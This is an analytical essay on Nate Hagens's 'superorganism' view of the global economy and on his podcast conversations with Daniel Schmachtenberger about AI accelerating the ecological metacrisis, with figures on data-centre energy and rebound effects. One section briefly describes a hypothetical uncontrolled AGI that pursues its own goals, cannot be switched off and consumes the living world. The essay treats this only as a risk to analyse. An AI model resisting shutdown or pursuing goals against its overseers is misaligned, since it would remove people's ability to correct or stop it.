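# Nate Hagens on artificial intelligence, the economic superorganism and the metacrisis

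## What does Nate Hagens mean by the superorganism?

Nate Hagens directs the Institute for the Study of Energy and Our Future, an American non-profit, and hosts *The Great Simplification*, a podcast in which he interviews specialists in energy, ecology, economics and technology. According to the podcast's *Nate Hagens* page, he spent ten years in finance, left Wall Street to study how those subjects fit together, and was managing editor of The Oil Drum, a website about energy supplies. According to *Constraints and Opportunities for Human Futures*, from the University of Texas at Austin, he had worked at Lehman Brothers and Salomon Brothers and made the change in 2003.

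Hagens uses "superorganism" to mean the global economy, seen as one energy-consuming whole whose behaviour no individual chose. Hagens (2019) set out the theory at length in *Economics for the Future*, which appeared in the 2020 volume of the journal *Ecological Economics*. He now argues that artificial intelligence makes the superorganism grow faster.

### The argument, step by step

Hagens starts with psychology. People evolved in small bands where status mattered, and they still care more about their rank than their absolute wealth. They also pursue novelty without an internal signal that they have had enough, and they favour the present over the future. In one experiment he cites, 75 per cent of people choosing a snack for next week picked fruit, while 70 per cent of those choosing for today picked chocolate. These traits did little damage while groups were small and had little to consume.

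After the climate warmed and stabilised about 11,000 years ago, farming let people produce more food than they immediately needed. The surplus fed specialists and rulers, and societies began to organise themselves around increasing it. They first measured surplus in grain and now measure it in money.

Hagens calls the economy a superorganism because its behaviour emerges from people following simple rules. He compares it to a flock of starlings, in which each bird responds to its neighbours and together they form a complex pattern that none of them intends. The human rules are roughly to cooperate with others to earn a financial surplus, behave in ways the culture accepts, and spend the surplus on comfort and pleasure. Billions of people following these rules produce an economy that ran on a constant 17 trillion watts in 2018. The economy also shapes how people behave, because it is organised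 around growth and rewards some behaviour while penalising the rest. The economist Lisi Krall, a guest on his podcast, gave the example of a person who might believe that expansion has to stop and still hope that their retirement portfolio expands.

Cheap fossil energy made this arrangement far larger. Economists usually assume that energy is only as important as its small share of costs. Hagens calls this view "energy blind" and cites estimates that energy input explains over 60 per cent of economic output in Germany and Japan.

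The last part of Hagens's argument concerns debt. Banks create money when they lend, and whoever spends that money buys something that took energy to make, so he treats money as a claim on energy and debt as a claim on future energy. He gives the example of an oil company that borrows to drill marginal wells. Its output rises for a while, then falls more steeply than it would have without the loan. He thinks whole economies behave like this, and points out that world debt grew faster than world GDP in every year from 1965.

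### Five hundred billion workers

The paper's best-known figure is the amount of human labour equivalent to a barrel of oil. A barrel of crude holds about 1,700 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy, and a labourer does about 0.6 kWh of work in a day, so a barrel equals some 2,800 working days, or about 11 years. Hagens then allows that people may convert energy into work 2.5 times more efficiently than machines do, which reduces the figure to 4.5 years. He estimates that the world uses fossil fuels equivalent to 110 billion barrels of oil a year. At 4.5 years of labour per barrel, that equals the work of about 500 billion people, compared with roughly 4 billion actual workers.

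His inputs aren't quite consistent. Fossil fuels supplied a little over 80 per cent of the 17 trillion watts, which over a year comes to about 70 billion barrels at 1,700 kWh each, not 110 billion. With 70 billion barrels, the army shrinks to a little over 300 billion, which is still enormous.

The 500 billion figure is a quantity of energy expressed in units of human muscle work. It shows how cheap mechanical work has become. At five cents per kWh, a price Hagens uses elsewhere in the paper, the energy in a day of human muscle work costs three cents. But the figure does not show how many people machines have replaced, as his own dairy example illustrates. A farmer milking by hand spends 120 hours a year on each cow, and electric milking machines that use 1,100 kWh cut this to 27 hours. By the barrel arithmetic, 1,100 kWh should replace about 730 days of labour, even after the allowance for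 efficiency, but the machines saved only 93 hours, or less than twelve days. Hagens himself notes that most industrial processes use hundreds or thousands of calories of fuel for each human calorie they replace. A lot of fuel also goes to heating furnaces and buildings, which no labourer could do.

### Thirty years against ten thousand

Hagens opens the paper by claiming that if the world economy keeps growing at about 3 per cent a year, people will use as much energy and material in the next 30 years or so as they did in the past 10,000.

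The mathematics behind it is sound. In a series that doubles each period, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, the next term (16) exceeds the sum of all the earlier ones (15). So under steady exponential growth, use in each doubling period is about equal to use in all previous time. At 3 per cent a year, doubling takes 23 years. Hagens also holds that the economy's energy use scales with GDP to the power of three quarters, as an animal's metabolism scales with its mass. By that rule, when GDP grows 3 per cent a year, energy use grows 2.2 per cent and doubles in 31 years, which is close to his figure.

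The weak point is the assumption that resource use keeps nearly that pace. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports that world energy demand rose by 1.3 per cent in 2025, just below the average of the previous decade. At that rate, demand doubles in 54 years. The real crossing point could come earlier or later, because past growth did not follow a single rate. The slow millennia before industry make the past total larger than the rule implies, while the fast growth of the twentieth century makes it smaller. But thirty years of growth at 1.3 per cent would use about a quarter less energy than thirty years at 3 per cent.

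Hagens's evidence is stronger for materials. He cites United Nations figures in which global extraction rose from 22 to 70 billion tonnes between 1970 and 2010, or 2.9 per cent a year, compared with 3.1 per cent for GDP. But his series ends in 2010, and a claim about the next thirty years needs later data.

### The metacrisis and the Great Simplification

The metacrisis is the view that ecological, technological and political dangers share underlying causes, so fixing them one at a time helps only briefly. Hagens proposes the superorganism as the shared cause and describes climate change and overpopulation as "downstream" of it. Talking with Krall on The Great Simplification (2023), he said that people who know about the metacrisis tend to underestimate the economy's momentum.

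Earth scientists use the term "planetary boundaries" for their estimates of how far systems such as climate and fresh water can be disturbed before the risk of lasting damage rises. If the same growing economy puts pressure on all of these systems, relieving one leaves the pressure on the others. Hagens makes this point about clean energy, saying that a carbon-neutral economy of the present size would still need vast quantities of minerals.

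Hagens expects economic growth to end whether or not anyone plans for it. He foresees a contraction as energy and materials become harder to obtain and borrowing can no longer make up the shortfall. He calls this the Great Simplification, which is also the title of his podcast. He distinguishes it from collapse, and calculates that a 30 per cent fall in American GDP would return income per person to its 1990s level. He would like societies to prepare by taxing non-renewable resources, setting minimum and maximum incomes, and reducing the role of speculative finance, but he doubts that leaders will act in advance.

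### Krall's version

Hagens told Krall that his work on the superorganism builds on hers and that of her co-author, the economist John Gowdy. Their accounts overlap a good deal but differ on what causes what.

Krall and Gowdy began with leafcutter ants and termites, which farm fungus and live in huge colonies with an elaborate division of labour. People who took up grain farming developed a similarly structured economy, though without the insects' specialised reproduction, so Krall calls it an economic superorganism rather than a biological one. She attributes the push to expand to grain itself. Farmers can store grain for a bad year, and since they can't predict the next harvest, they maximise this one. Ploughing for annual crops also wears out the soil, and farmers make up the loss by planting more.

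Hagens asked Krall whether surplus drives the system or the reverse. She answered that the system drives the surplus, and that capitalism was fully formed before industry took up fossil fuel, which then changed capitalism's scale and dynamics. Hagens agrees that the system began with agriculture, but he puts much more weight on energy and individual psychology. Krall is wary of psychological explanations. In her interview with Duncan, in *New Ecological Economics*, she denied that inherent human greed explains the crisis and blamed a path of social evolution that began with farming. The difference matters for remedies because people can change institutions more readily than inherited drives, though Krall doubts that either is easy to change.

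### Has growth come apart from resource use?

The evidence against Hagens comes mostly from work on growth, emissions and debt in general, and the studies below are not replies to him.

Economists speak of relative decoupling when resource use grows more slowly than GDP, and of absolute decoupling when it falls while GDP rises. Hagens wrote that the world had seen no absolute decoupling of energy since 1965 and only negligible relative decoupling, about 0.5 per cent a year. He also cited a 99.4 per cent correlation between energy and GDP. This correlation is weaker evidence against decoupling than it seems, because two series that both rise for decades will correlate closely even if one grows half as fast as the other.

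The link between energy use and GDP has recently been looser than he described. In 2025 world GDP grew by 3.1 per cent and energy demand by 1.3 per cent, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*. Under his three-quarters rule, energy demand would have grown by 2.3 per cent. Energy used per unit of GDP fell by nearly 2 per cent, in line with the average for 2010 to 2019. Hagens had also argued that renewables only add to fossil energy. That was no longer true of electricity in 2025, when renewable and nuclear generation grew by more than demand and fossil generation fell slightly. But total use of coal, oil and gas each increased, as did total energy use, so his claim about absolute decoupling of energy from GDP still holds globally.

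Carbon dioxide emissions have decoupled further from economic growth. *Global carbon budget* (2026), published by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, reports that 40 economies significantly cut their fossil emissions while growing between 2016 and 2025, up from 22 in the decade before. Those 40 produce 26 per cent of the world's fossil emissions. Hagens objected to earlier lists of this kind on the grounds that rich countries had moved their dirty manufacturing abroad. Consumption-based accounts address this by assigning emissions to the country that uses the goods. On this basis, Green reported in *92% of the global economy is decoupling emissions from growth*, for the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, that economies with 92 per cent of world GDP decoupled between 2015 and 2023. That figure overstates the result because it counts relative as well as absolute decoupling, but exported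 emissions can no longer explain the trend away.

The atmosphere responds to total world emissions, and on those Hagens's best reply remains strong. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that fossil CO2 emissions will fall by 0.4 per cent this year, due partly to solar and wind power and partly to the oil shock from the Iran conflict. But total emissions rise when deforestation and other land use are included. The project's scientists do not think clean energy is growing fast enough yet for a lasting decline. Hagens was too confident that growth and falling emissions cannot go together, but it is still unclear whether they can do so worldwide and quickly enough.

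### Does debt force the economy to grow?

Hagens says the drive for growth is intensified partly because banks create the money they lend but not the interest due on it. It seems to follow that borrowers as a group can pay what they owe only if the economy, and lending with it, keeps expanding.

Jackson and Victor (2015), in *Credit creation and the ‘growth imperative’*, tested this reasoning with a simulated national economy. Their model tracks every payment between households, firms, banks and government, so that one party's spending is always another's income. They gave it a GDP of $2 trillion, 5 per cent interest on loans, and starting values with no built-in source of growth. Output stayed flat at that interest rate and at every other rate they tried from zero to 15 per cent. This is because banks pay the interest out to depositors and shareholders, who spend it, and borrowers earn it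 back.

They then cut consumer spending temporarily by 5 per cent, and output fluctuated and then settled. The economy collapsed only when the government cut spending to balance its budget whatever the consequences. In another run, the economy began with 2 per cent growth and reached a stationary state as the government gradually stopped increasing its spending.

The model leaves out prices, housing and any trade imbalance, and Jackson and Victor do not claim that capitalism is free of pressure to grow. Firms seek profit by raising output per worker, for instance, so without growth they need fewer workers. *The Structure Agency Relation of Growth Imperative Hypotheses in a Credit Economy* instead derives a growth imperative from stagnation, in which the way people save and choose their assets keeps the interest rate too high for full employment. Hagens can still appeal to such pressures.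 He also predicts contraction, with global debt already above 300 per cent of GDP, whereas Jackson and Victor simulated a flat economy, not a shrinking one. Nor does their model undermine his oil-field argument that borrowing brings extraction forward. But interest by itself does not compel growth, and Hagens's theory is stronger without the claim that it does.

### Is nobody driving?

Hagens writes that no one is driving the "societal bus", neither billionaires nor politicians, and that everyone is complicit in dependence on carbon but no one is to blame for it. A sceptic can object that this wording spreads responsibility evenly over people with very unequal power. By his own figures, an American uses 20 times as much energy as a Filipino. His history also includes many deliberate decisions, such as governments and central banks redesigning the financial system after 2008, and the United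 States and Brazil choosing to strip away environmental protection. Krall's version makes the inequality more explicit, because she defines capitalism by a hierarchy between those who own the means of production and those who work for them.

The best reply also comes partly from Krall. She grants that fossil fuel companies have deceived the public, but says they are playing by the rules of the game, and that blaming them doesn't change an economy that gets 80 per cent of its energy from fossil fuel. Hagens recalled on the same episode that Gowdy, asked what could be done, had proposed voting the Republicans out of office. Hagens and Krall both thought this wouldn't change the underlying dynamics.

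They are probably right that changing the players is not enough. But people make the rules, and some have far more say over them than others. Krall's own demand, a hard cap on carbon, would have to pass a legislature against organised opposition. Change is already under way in China, which accounts for half of the emissions that renewable energy and electric vehicles now avoid worldwide, by the Global Carbon Project's count. Its fossil emissions are set to fall by 0.9 per cent this year. The superorganism is a reasonable description of how growth persists without a plan, but it leaves out most of the politics of who could change its course.

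## How would AI accelerate existing crises?

In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Hagens published a three-hour conversation with Daniel Schmachtenberger, a founding member of the Consilience Project, which aims to improve public debate. The conversation, episode 71 of The Great Simplification, combined Hagens's work on energy and money with Schmachtenberger's work on dangerous new technologies. They argued that AI would speed up the superorganism and, with it, the whole metacrisis. In his written introduction to the episode, *Artificial Intelligence and The Superorganism*, Hagens warned that the environmental risk goes far beyond the energy and materials the machines use. Most of the reasoning is Schmachtenberger's, though Hagens supplied the economics and many of the objections.

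### Intelligence and wisdom

Schmachtenberger defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Most goals concern a few measures, for some people, over a limited time. Hagens calls this a narrow-boundary view, and contrasts it with a wide-boundary view that includes everyone, other species and the future. Schmachtenberger gives the example of an agency that fights hunger. If its budget depends on how many people it feeds, well-meaning staff will favour fertilisers and pesticides even where these create dead zones in the ocean and kill pollinators.

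He defines wisdom as noticing what the chosen measures leave out and giving up some gains because of it. He thinks this is harder than achieving a goal, because people can easily measure the effect they intended, while the side effects may fall on people and species they never thought to count.

The contrast is too simple, because finding side effects also takes intelligence. In 1974 two chemists in California worked out that the gas in spray cans would damage the ozone layer, a decade before anyone knew of the ozone hole. But knowing about a harm does not make people stop causing it, and the rest of Schmachtenberger's argument depends only on that point.

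### The plough

Schmachtenberger attributes the lack of restraint to competition. In a multipolar trap, each competitor must do what harms them all, because whoever abstains loses. He illustrates this with a thought experiment, which he says did not happen exactly this way anywhere. A people who revere the buffalo refuse to castrate one and whip it to pull a plough. Their neighbours do it, harvest more food, grow in number and survive the bad years. The plough has become an "obligate" technology, one that rivals must adopt, or match with something comparable, to avoid falling behind. The Consilience Project, in a paper he cites, makes the same point about smartphones, which people could once ignore without disadvantage but now struggle to do without.

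How much pressure people face to adopt a technology depends on what they would lose without it. Someone without a smartphone loses convenience and perhaps some work, but a people without modern weapons may lose its land. The Amish, whom Schmachtenberger mentions as an extreme case of refusing technology, can still farm with horses because American law stops better-equipped neighbours from seizing their fields.

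His own example of the Sabbath supports this. Without a day of rest, people who work seven days a week get ahead and the others have to follow, until no one has time for their children. A rule that binds everyone removes that advantage, and ancient Jewish law enforced the Sabbath with the death penalty. Hagens asked whether AI developers who chose wisdom would still lose to those who didn't. Schmachtenberger answered that agreement is a way out of a multipolar trap, but a hard one without a common enforcer. A state can stop logging companies from felling its national forests. States have no comparable authority above them, and each has to worry that the others are secretly cheating.

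### A tool for every purpose

Schmachtenberger thinks AI combines with other technologies more widely than any tool before it. Computing helps people build nuclear weapons and engineer microbes, while a nuclear weapon doesn't help its owner engineer a microbe. He calls AI "omni-use", in contrast to "dual-use" technologies, which have both civilian and military applications. A system that searches for new medicines can also search for chemical weapons, and one that makes supply chains efficient can help an attacker find where to break them. Whoever develops AI for one purpose makes it easier for everyone else to pursue their own.

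Companies, states and armies have the most power to use AI. Companies owe their shareholders a return, states and armies fear their rivals, and they all seldom pay for the harm they do to others. In episode 132 of The Great Simplification, from July 2024, Schmachtenberger illustrated this with PFAS, a family of industrial chemicals that hardly break down. He put the industry at 30 to 40 billion dollars a year, and cited an estimate that cleaning up each year's new pollution would cost 16 trillion dollars. A company that paid its share of that cost while its competitors did not would go out of business.

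If these actors get a better means of reaching their goals, they will pursue the same goals faster. So in episode 71 he concluded that AI is less a separate danger than "an accelerant to all of them". Both men think even AI's efficiency gains will feed the process, because greater efficiency raises total consumption, an effect known as the Jevons paradox.

The same argument applies to electricity and literacy, which serve almost any purpose, became hard to refuse, and helped armies and companies as well as hospitals and schools. Hagens would probably agree, since he placed AI at the end of a series that runs from farm surpluses through fossil fuels and debt to the internet. But that series also brought enormous benefits. Schmidtz, in *Science, Technology, and Value*, points out that technology has added decades to life expectancy, though he grants that we may be standing on the edge of a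 cliff.

Schmachtenberger gives two reasons for thinking this time is different. One is that AI reproduces the human ability that makes all other tools, but this is a difference of degree, since literacy also helped people invent things. His better reason is that earlier societies could ruin only their own region, while the industrial economy is already pressing against planetary boundaries, where the same acceleration does more damage. The thesis therefore depends heavily on how near those boundaries are, which is a question for earth scientists and has little to do with AI.

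The argument also has a gap, because if AI can serve every purpose, it can serve restraint too. It can find leaks in gas pipelines, as Schmachtenberger acknowledges, and it could help inspectors check that countries are keeping a treaty. The pessimistic conclusion depends on who uses AI and what they want from it. He accepts this, and says people with different institutions would use AI for different things. But present institutions have mixed effects. Some states that compete in AI also pass environmental laws, and 40 economies have cut their fossil emissions while growing.

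### Why uncontrolled AGI is a separate risk

In the accelerant argument, AI helps people achieve their own goals. But artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual task a human can, might have goals of its own. Schmachtenberger describes a system that nobody can switch off and that takes the matter of the living world for some other use. It doesn't need a greedy company or hostile army to direct it. He therefore counts uncontrolled AGI as one risk within the metacrisis, alongside engineered pandemics and ecological collapse, while AI that people control makes all of these risks worse.

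The same competition drives both dangers. Hagens asked why a company that wants profit would build something that might kill everyone. Schmachtenberger compared this to countries acquiring nuclear weapons, and added that the people who rush ahead tend to see the opportunity and discount the risk.

Removing one danger would still leave the other. Even if engineers made an AGI that obeyed its owner perfectly, the owner could use it to empty the oceans of fish. A society could also lose control of an AGI after bringing its markets and armies under control.

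### Growth or narrow goals?

Hagens told Schmachtenberger that he had thought of the global market's compulsion to grow as the underlying problem. Schmachtenberger replied that growth is a by-product of people pursuing narrow goals. For example, someone builds up a surplus to be more secure, which makes a rival less secure, so the rival builds up a larger one. Both economies expand, although neither party wanted growth for its own sake. In episode 132, Schmachtenberger traced this back to people using power to gain more power, as Alexander the Great and Genghis Khan did without modern markets. Markets have since become the most efficient way to do this, and he thinks AI could eventually replace them.

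Hagens thinks that once growth ends, efficiency will save resources, because it will no longer feed expansion. He also expects energy shortages to arrive before Schmachtenberger's worst scenarios, though he defers to Schmachtenberger on AI. Schmachtenberger, by contrast, expects rivalry to outlast growth. He says that when resources run short, armies will keep their supply even if poor people can't eat.

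Schmachtenberger's version explains more than Hagens's. It covers communist states and early civilisations that ruined their soil, and it doesn't need the claim that interest forces an economy to grow. Hagens repeated that claim in episode 71, but Jackson and Victor's model contradicts it. Schmachtenberger's version is also less precise, though, while Hagens's is about something statisticians measure. A vaccination campaign has a narrow goal too, and Schmachtenberger's theory gives no way to tell in advance which narrow goals will lead to disaster.

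### Two bad futures and a third attractor

Schmachtenberger sees the world heading towards one of two bad outcomes. If competing groups keep their independence, multipolar traps drive them to catastrophe. If one group becomes strong enough to restrain all the others, nobody can restrain it, and the result is dystopia. AI makes the second outcome more feasible. In episode 132, he observed that past despots couldn't read everyone's messages, but AI can, and it can combine them with daily satellite images of the whole planet.

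He hopes for a "third attractor", a term from mathematics, where an attractor is a state towards which a system tends. It would be a new way of making collective decisions that could prevent global catastrophes while keeping checks and balances. Computing would support it as the printing press supported democracy, but an AI would not rule.

Schmachtenberger has described what this system must avoid in much more detail than how it would work. One concrete proposal, from episode 132, is an international agreement that would require countries to close a megawatt of fossil power for every new megawatt of renewable power. Hagens objected that the swap would be physically impossible at today's level of energy use, so people would also have to want less. Schmachtenberger agreed that law, culture and technology have to change together.

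The choice between catastrophe and dystopia is less stark than he suggests. Catching everyone who cheats on an agreement may take a lot of surveillance, but inspectors can watch particular factories without watching everybody.

### The Montreal Protocol

Countries have already escaped one multipolar trap without a world government. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In *The Crisis That United Humanity*, an episode of the technology podcast Your Undivided Attention, the atmospheric scientist Susan Solomon described how Americans turned away from spray cans in the 1970s. American manufacturers lost sales while European ones kept selling to the rest of the world, which gave the American companies a reason to want common rules.

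About 25 countries joined the Montreal Protocol at first, and according to Solomon the original 1987 agreement only froze production of the chemicals it covered. Later versions tightened the limits, and the members paid poorer countries' extra costs. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* says the treaty also restricts trade in these chemicals with countries outside it and requires members to report their figures every year. This made staying out less advantageous and cheating easier to detect. Jehn (2026), in *The Success and Failure of the Montreal Protocol*, credits the treaty with cutting the substances it covers by almost 100 per cent and notes that every country that ever produced large amounts has joined.

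The conditions for phasing out CFCs were unusually good. Only about a dozen companies made the chemicals, and Jehn finds that the big producers backed the phase-out only once they had substitutes. GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, from a Geneva foundation for science and diplomacy, also points to the clear stakes, and suggests PFAS as the problem most likely to benefit from the same approach. AI resembles CFCs in that few companies build the most powerful systems. But it has no obvious substitute, and it offers a military advantage that CFCs did not. Solomon, who says she is no expert on AI, doubts that its makers will respond as the chemical companies did, because they see so much money to be made.

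Schmachtenberger would probably discount the CFC case. He said in episode 132 that the treaty protecting Antarctica from mining has held only because companies could find easier resources elsewhere, and one could say that substitutes made CFCs equally easy to give up. That objection is partly fair, but if every successful agreement counts as an easy case, no agreement can count as evidence against the theory. The better lesson is that negotiators can make a case easier by paying those who would lose from a ban and penalising those who stay out. Schmachtenberger never claims that the traps are inescapable. He calls the argument that nobody can stop the AI race "motivated reasoning", and complains that governments spend heavily on arms races and almost nothing on finding ways to end them.

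### Leaded petrol and the burden of proof

In episode 132, Schmachtenberger argues that societies can't safely wait for AI to do harm before they regulate it, because the harm could be too large and too fast to undo. His example is leaded petrol. Companies put lead into petrol, cars spread it everywhere, and regulators acted only after it had harmed people across the United States. He puts the American loss at a billion IQ points, without giving a source. He invokes the precautionary principle, under which the promoters of an action that might do catastrophic and irreversible harm should have to prove that it is safe before they go ahead.

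Hagens asked who would enforce this. He pointed out that AI developers can use the same principle to argue for AI, by claiming that nuclear war and ecological collapse are so close that it is worth the risk. Schmachtenberger answered that whoever leads an arms race can offer the others a binding deal, much as only the winner of a war can be generous. But he had admitted earlier in the conversation that the leaders don't want a deal because they expect to win, so his answer doesn't explain why they would offer one.

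The word "prove" raises a further difficulty. In episode 71 Schmachtenberger conceded that no safety analysis can foresee every effect of a technology. Nobody could then prove a general-purpose tool safe, so a strict reading of the principle would forbid AI altogether, including uses that he agrees might speed up cancer treatments. The principle works better when regulators apply it to a specific irreversible harm, such as help with making a pandemic virus, and say beforehand what evidence would satisfy them.

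### Can "the thriving of all life" guide a design?

Schmachtenberger says that only a group whose goal is "the thriving of all life in perpetuity" could safely build a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. An engineer couldn't follow this as an instruction, because it doesn't specify whose interests come first when one species thrives at the expense of another, as mosquitoes do at the expense of people. There is also no test that would show whether a machine had met the goal.

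He replies that it can't be a target at all. A planner who adds inequality and carbon to GDP will still leave something out, and a powerful enough optimiser will destroy whatever was left out. He also argues that any single value becomes harmful when pursued alone, as when someone who values only honesty tells the Nazis who is hiding in the house. For him, wisdom is seeing the difference between what scores best on the measures and what one ought to do.

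That is a good warning against handing decisions to a formula, but designers still have to build something. The Consilience Project proposes "axiological design", in which designers treat a product's effects on minds and societies as goals and limits from the start. It admits that nobody yet knows how to do this at scale. In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller reports a more basic problem. Although most philosophers of technology now deny that technology is neutral, it remains unclear whether talk of values in technology makes factual claims or is only a figure of speech. Designers can work with values only where someone has turned them into observable effects. "The thriving of all life" may still be a useful reason to stop and ask who would be harmed, but it can't settle the answer.

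### What would prove the thesis wrong?

Schmachtenberger invited listeners to correct him, and said it would be "awesome to be wrong about this". In episode 132 he named fossil fuel use as a measure, saying that decades of climate science, treaties and spending have not even slowed its growth, and that the few dips came from recessions and the pandemic. A lasting fall in world fossil fuel use while the economy grew would therefore be evidence against his view. The small fall in fossil emissions projected for 2026 isn't yet such evidence, because an oil shock caused part of it.

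Hagens came close to a forecast in episode 71, when he asked why climate experts weren't discussing the possibility that AI could bring carbon dioxide to 500 parts per million within a decade. The level in 2023 was about 420 parts per million and had been rising by two or three a year. Reaching 500 by 2033 would require a rise of about eight a year, roughly three times as fast, and the increase has not come close to that rate so far.

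The broader claim, that AI accelerates every part of the metacrisis, is much harder to refute. It doesn't specify a date, and Schmachtenberger has an answer to apparent signs of progress. He says that sales of organic food have risen but so has total pesticide use, which suggests to him that organic food just became another market. That can be a fair point in a particular case if the totals really are rising. But rising totals wouldn't show that AI was responsible, since fossil fuel use was growing long before AI existed. Testing the claim requires comparing what happens in an industry that adopts AI with what would have happened without it.

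## Does the evidence show that AI raises energy use and extraction?

Data centres use a lot of electricity, but Hagens called this "the micro view" in *Frankly 56 Transcript*, a March 2024 solo talk on oil supplies. He worries more about the consumption that AI speeds up elsewhere. He said AI will act as a "larger straw" that draws down oil and ecosystems faster. In May 2025 he said the same of minerals, but only if AI raises productivity or improves extraction.

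A larger straw empties the glass sooner without adding to what is in it. Hagens also applies this image to shale oil and the debt that paid for it, which he thinks produced a little new oil but mostly brought later production forward. The distinction matters for the climate because AI raises cumulative emissions if it makes more oil recoverable, but not if it only speeds up the pumping of oil that companies would have sold anyway.

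AI could raise energy use and extraction in four ways. Its data centres need power. It makes some activities more efficient, so people may do more of them. It can lower the cost of extraction until poorer deposits are worth working, and it may make the whole economy grow faster.

### The power AI itself uses

Spencer and Singh (2026), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a report for the International Energy Agency (IEA), estimate that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025. They start from the number of servers that manufacturers ship, estimate the power each one draws, and add cooling and other overheads. World electricity consumption was 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust to recent shocks*, so data centres used about 1.7 per cent of it. Another IEA page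 puts the share at 1.5 per cent. Data centres used about 0.4 per cent of all the energy that final users consume, including fuel for vehicles and furnaces. These figures cover every kind of data centre, not only those that run AI.

Data centres used 17 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and those built for AI used 50 per cent more, while world electricity demand rose by 3 per cent. Spencer and Singh expect data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3 per cent of world electricity demand.

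Earlier, in Frankly 56, Hagens repeated Elon Musk's prediction that AI's energy use would grow tenfold in six months and tenfold again in the next six. Hagens thought this growth clearly unsustainable. Data-centre consumption in fact rose by 16 per cent in 2024.

The show notes for episode 132 of The Great Simplification, *Silicon Dreams and Carbon Nightmares*, direct listeners to a briefing paper by the Civilization Research Institute. The institute thought data centres might use 1,400 TWh by 2026, nearly three times what they actually used in 2025. It also estimated that making 10,000 processors to train GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, left 965,000 tonnes of waste rock, or 97 tonnes per processor. The paper also gives a figure of 2.6 tonnes of waste per kilogram of circuit board. At that rate, each processor would need 37 kilograms of board to account for 97 tonnes of waste, but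 a processor card weighs only one or two kilograms. The two estimates count different metals, which may explain part of the gap.

### Rebound and the Jevons paradox

Efficiency improvements often save less energy than engineers expect, because they make an activity cheaper and people do more of it. Economists call this shortfall the rebound effect and calculate it as one minus the actual saving divided by the expected saving.

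Suppose a mine uses 100 units of energy and AI cuts the energy needed per tonne by 20 per cent. The expected saving is 20 units. If lower costs lead the mine to produce 10 per cent more, it uses 110 × 0.8 = 88 units and saves 12. The rebound is 1 − 12/20, or 40 per cent. If output rises by 30 per cent instead, the mine uses 130 × 0.8 = 104 units, which is 4 more than before. The rebound is 1 − (−4/20), or 120 per cent. A rebound above 100 per cent is the Jevons paradox, also called backfire. In this example, it occurs if output rises by more than 25 per cent.

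Lower energy bills alone would seldom push output that far. If energy makes up 30 per cent of the mine's costs, the saving reduces its total costs by 6 per cent. Customers would have to buy 25 per cent more ore in response to a 6 per cent price cut, and demand for most raw materials is much less sensitive to price than that. AI may also save labour and prevent breakdowns, which would lower the price further, but the resulting extra output would have little to do with energy efficiency.

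Hagens nevertheless expects "the mother of all Jevons paradoxes". He points to lighting, where people moved from whale oil and kerosene to increasingly efficient bulbs and used more and more electricity. The institute cites estimates of rebound as high as 208 per cent for China and 172 per cent across 30 American industries. These estimates concern energy efficiency in general, not AI, and they vary too much to give a rate for AI. Within the American estimates, the rebound was 104 per cent in communications and 381 per cent in agriculture.

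A simpler argument in the show notes is that since 1996 efficiency has risen by 36 per cent and energy use by 63 per cent. These figures don't measure rebound, because population and incomes also grew in those years, and people might have used even more energy without the efficiency gains.

AI computing looks like a better example. Spencer and Singh report that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, yet consumption by AI data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025. If efficiency caused all of that growth, the rebound was 156 per cent of the expected 90 per cent saving. But people also used AI more because it had become more capable. Many began generating video or running agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text reply. Lower costs must have encouraged some of this, but the figures don't show how much.

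### Oil, gas and mining

Oil companies already use AI to extract oil more cheaply. Hagens said American shale operators rely on it to monitor fracking in real time, which gives them the confidence to work on two or three wells at once. He noted that a well can take 10,000 tons of sand, or about a thousand lorryloads, so the extra oil also requires a lot of other material. Among the institute's examples, the chip maker Nvidia and the survey company Shearwater processed seismic surveys ten times faster, and machine learning cut unproductive time on some drilling projects by 20 to 50 per cent.

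The podcast overstated how widely oil companies have adopted AI. According to The Great Simplification's show notes, 92 per cent of oil companies are "in contract with AI companies". In the briefing paper, that figure includes oil and gas companies that only plan to invest in AI within two years, and only half of executives said they had begun to use it in their organisations. Spencer and Singh also found that, between 2018 and 2024, AI specialists' average share of the workforce was 40 per cent smaller in utilities, oil, gas and mining than in sectors such as finance, education and technology.

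Faster surveys and fewer idle rigs lower costs, but none of these examples shows how many extra barrels resulted. A company that finds a cheap field may leave an expensive one undeveloped, or push a rival out of the market. Hagens gives no figures for minerals in either talk.

The institute cites Villoria (2019), who found that when farm productivity rises in one region, farmers there tend to clear more land, but productivity gains in the rest of the world more than offset this. Without those gains, farmers would have needed another 125 million hectares to meet demand for food between 2001 and 2010. The institute also cites Garcia and colleagues (2020), who found strong rebound in poorer countries that farm for export. The overall effect depends on the market, so a study of one mine or oil field can't show whether extraction rises worldwide.

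Hagens is cautious about how much oil AI will add. By his figures, companies now recover 5 to 8 per cent of the oil in place. He considered whether AI might raise this to between 7 and 10 per cent, which would yield 25 to 40 per cent more oil from the same rock. He doubted it would, because the work depends on highly specialised human expertise, and he expected AI to help without dramatically changing the course of world oil production. But he had also begun to think that AI might keep growth going long enough for damage to the oceans and climate to become the limit on the economy. He had previously expected a financial contraction to come first.

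### Energy for a faster-growing economy

Hagens cares most about the fourth effect, which economists can so far only model. Spencer and Singh used projections from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its economists started from experiments on how much AI helps people with particular tasks. They then estimated the gain for each industry and traced the effects through trade between industries and countries. They projected that AI would make world GDP between 1.3 and 3.8 per cent larger in 2035 than it would otherwise be.

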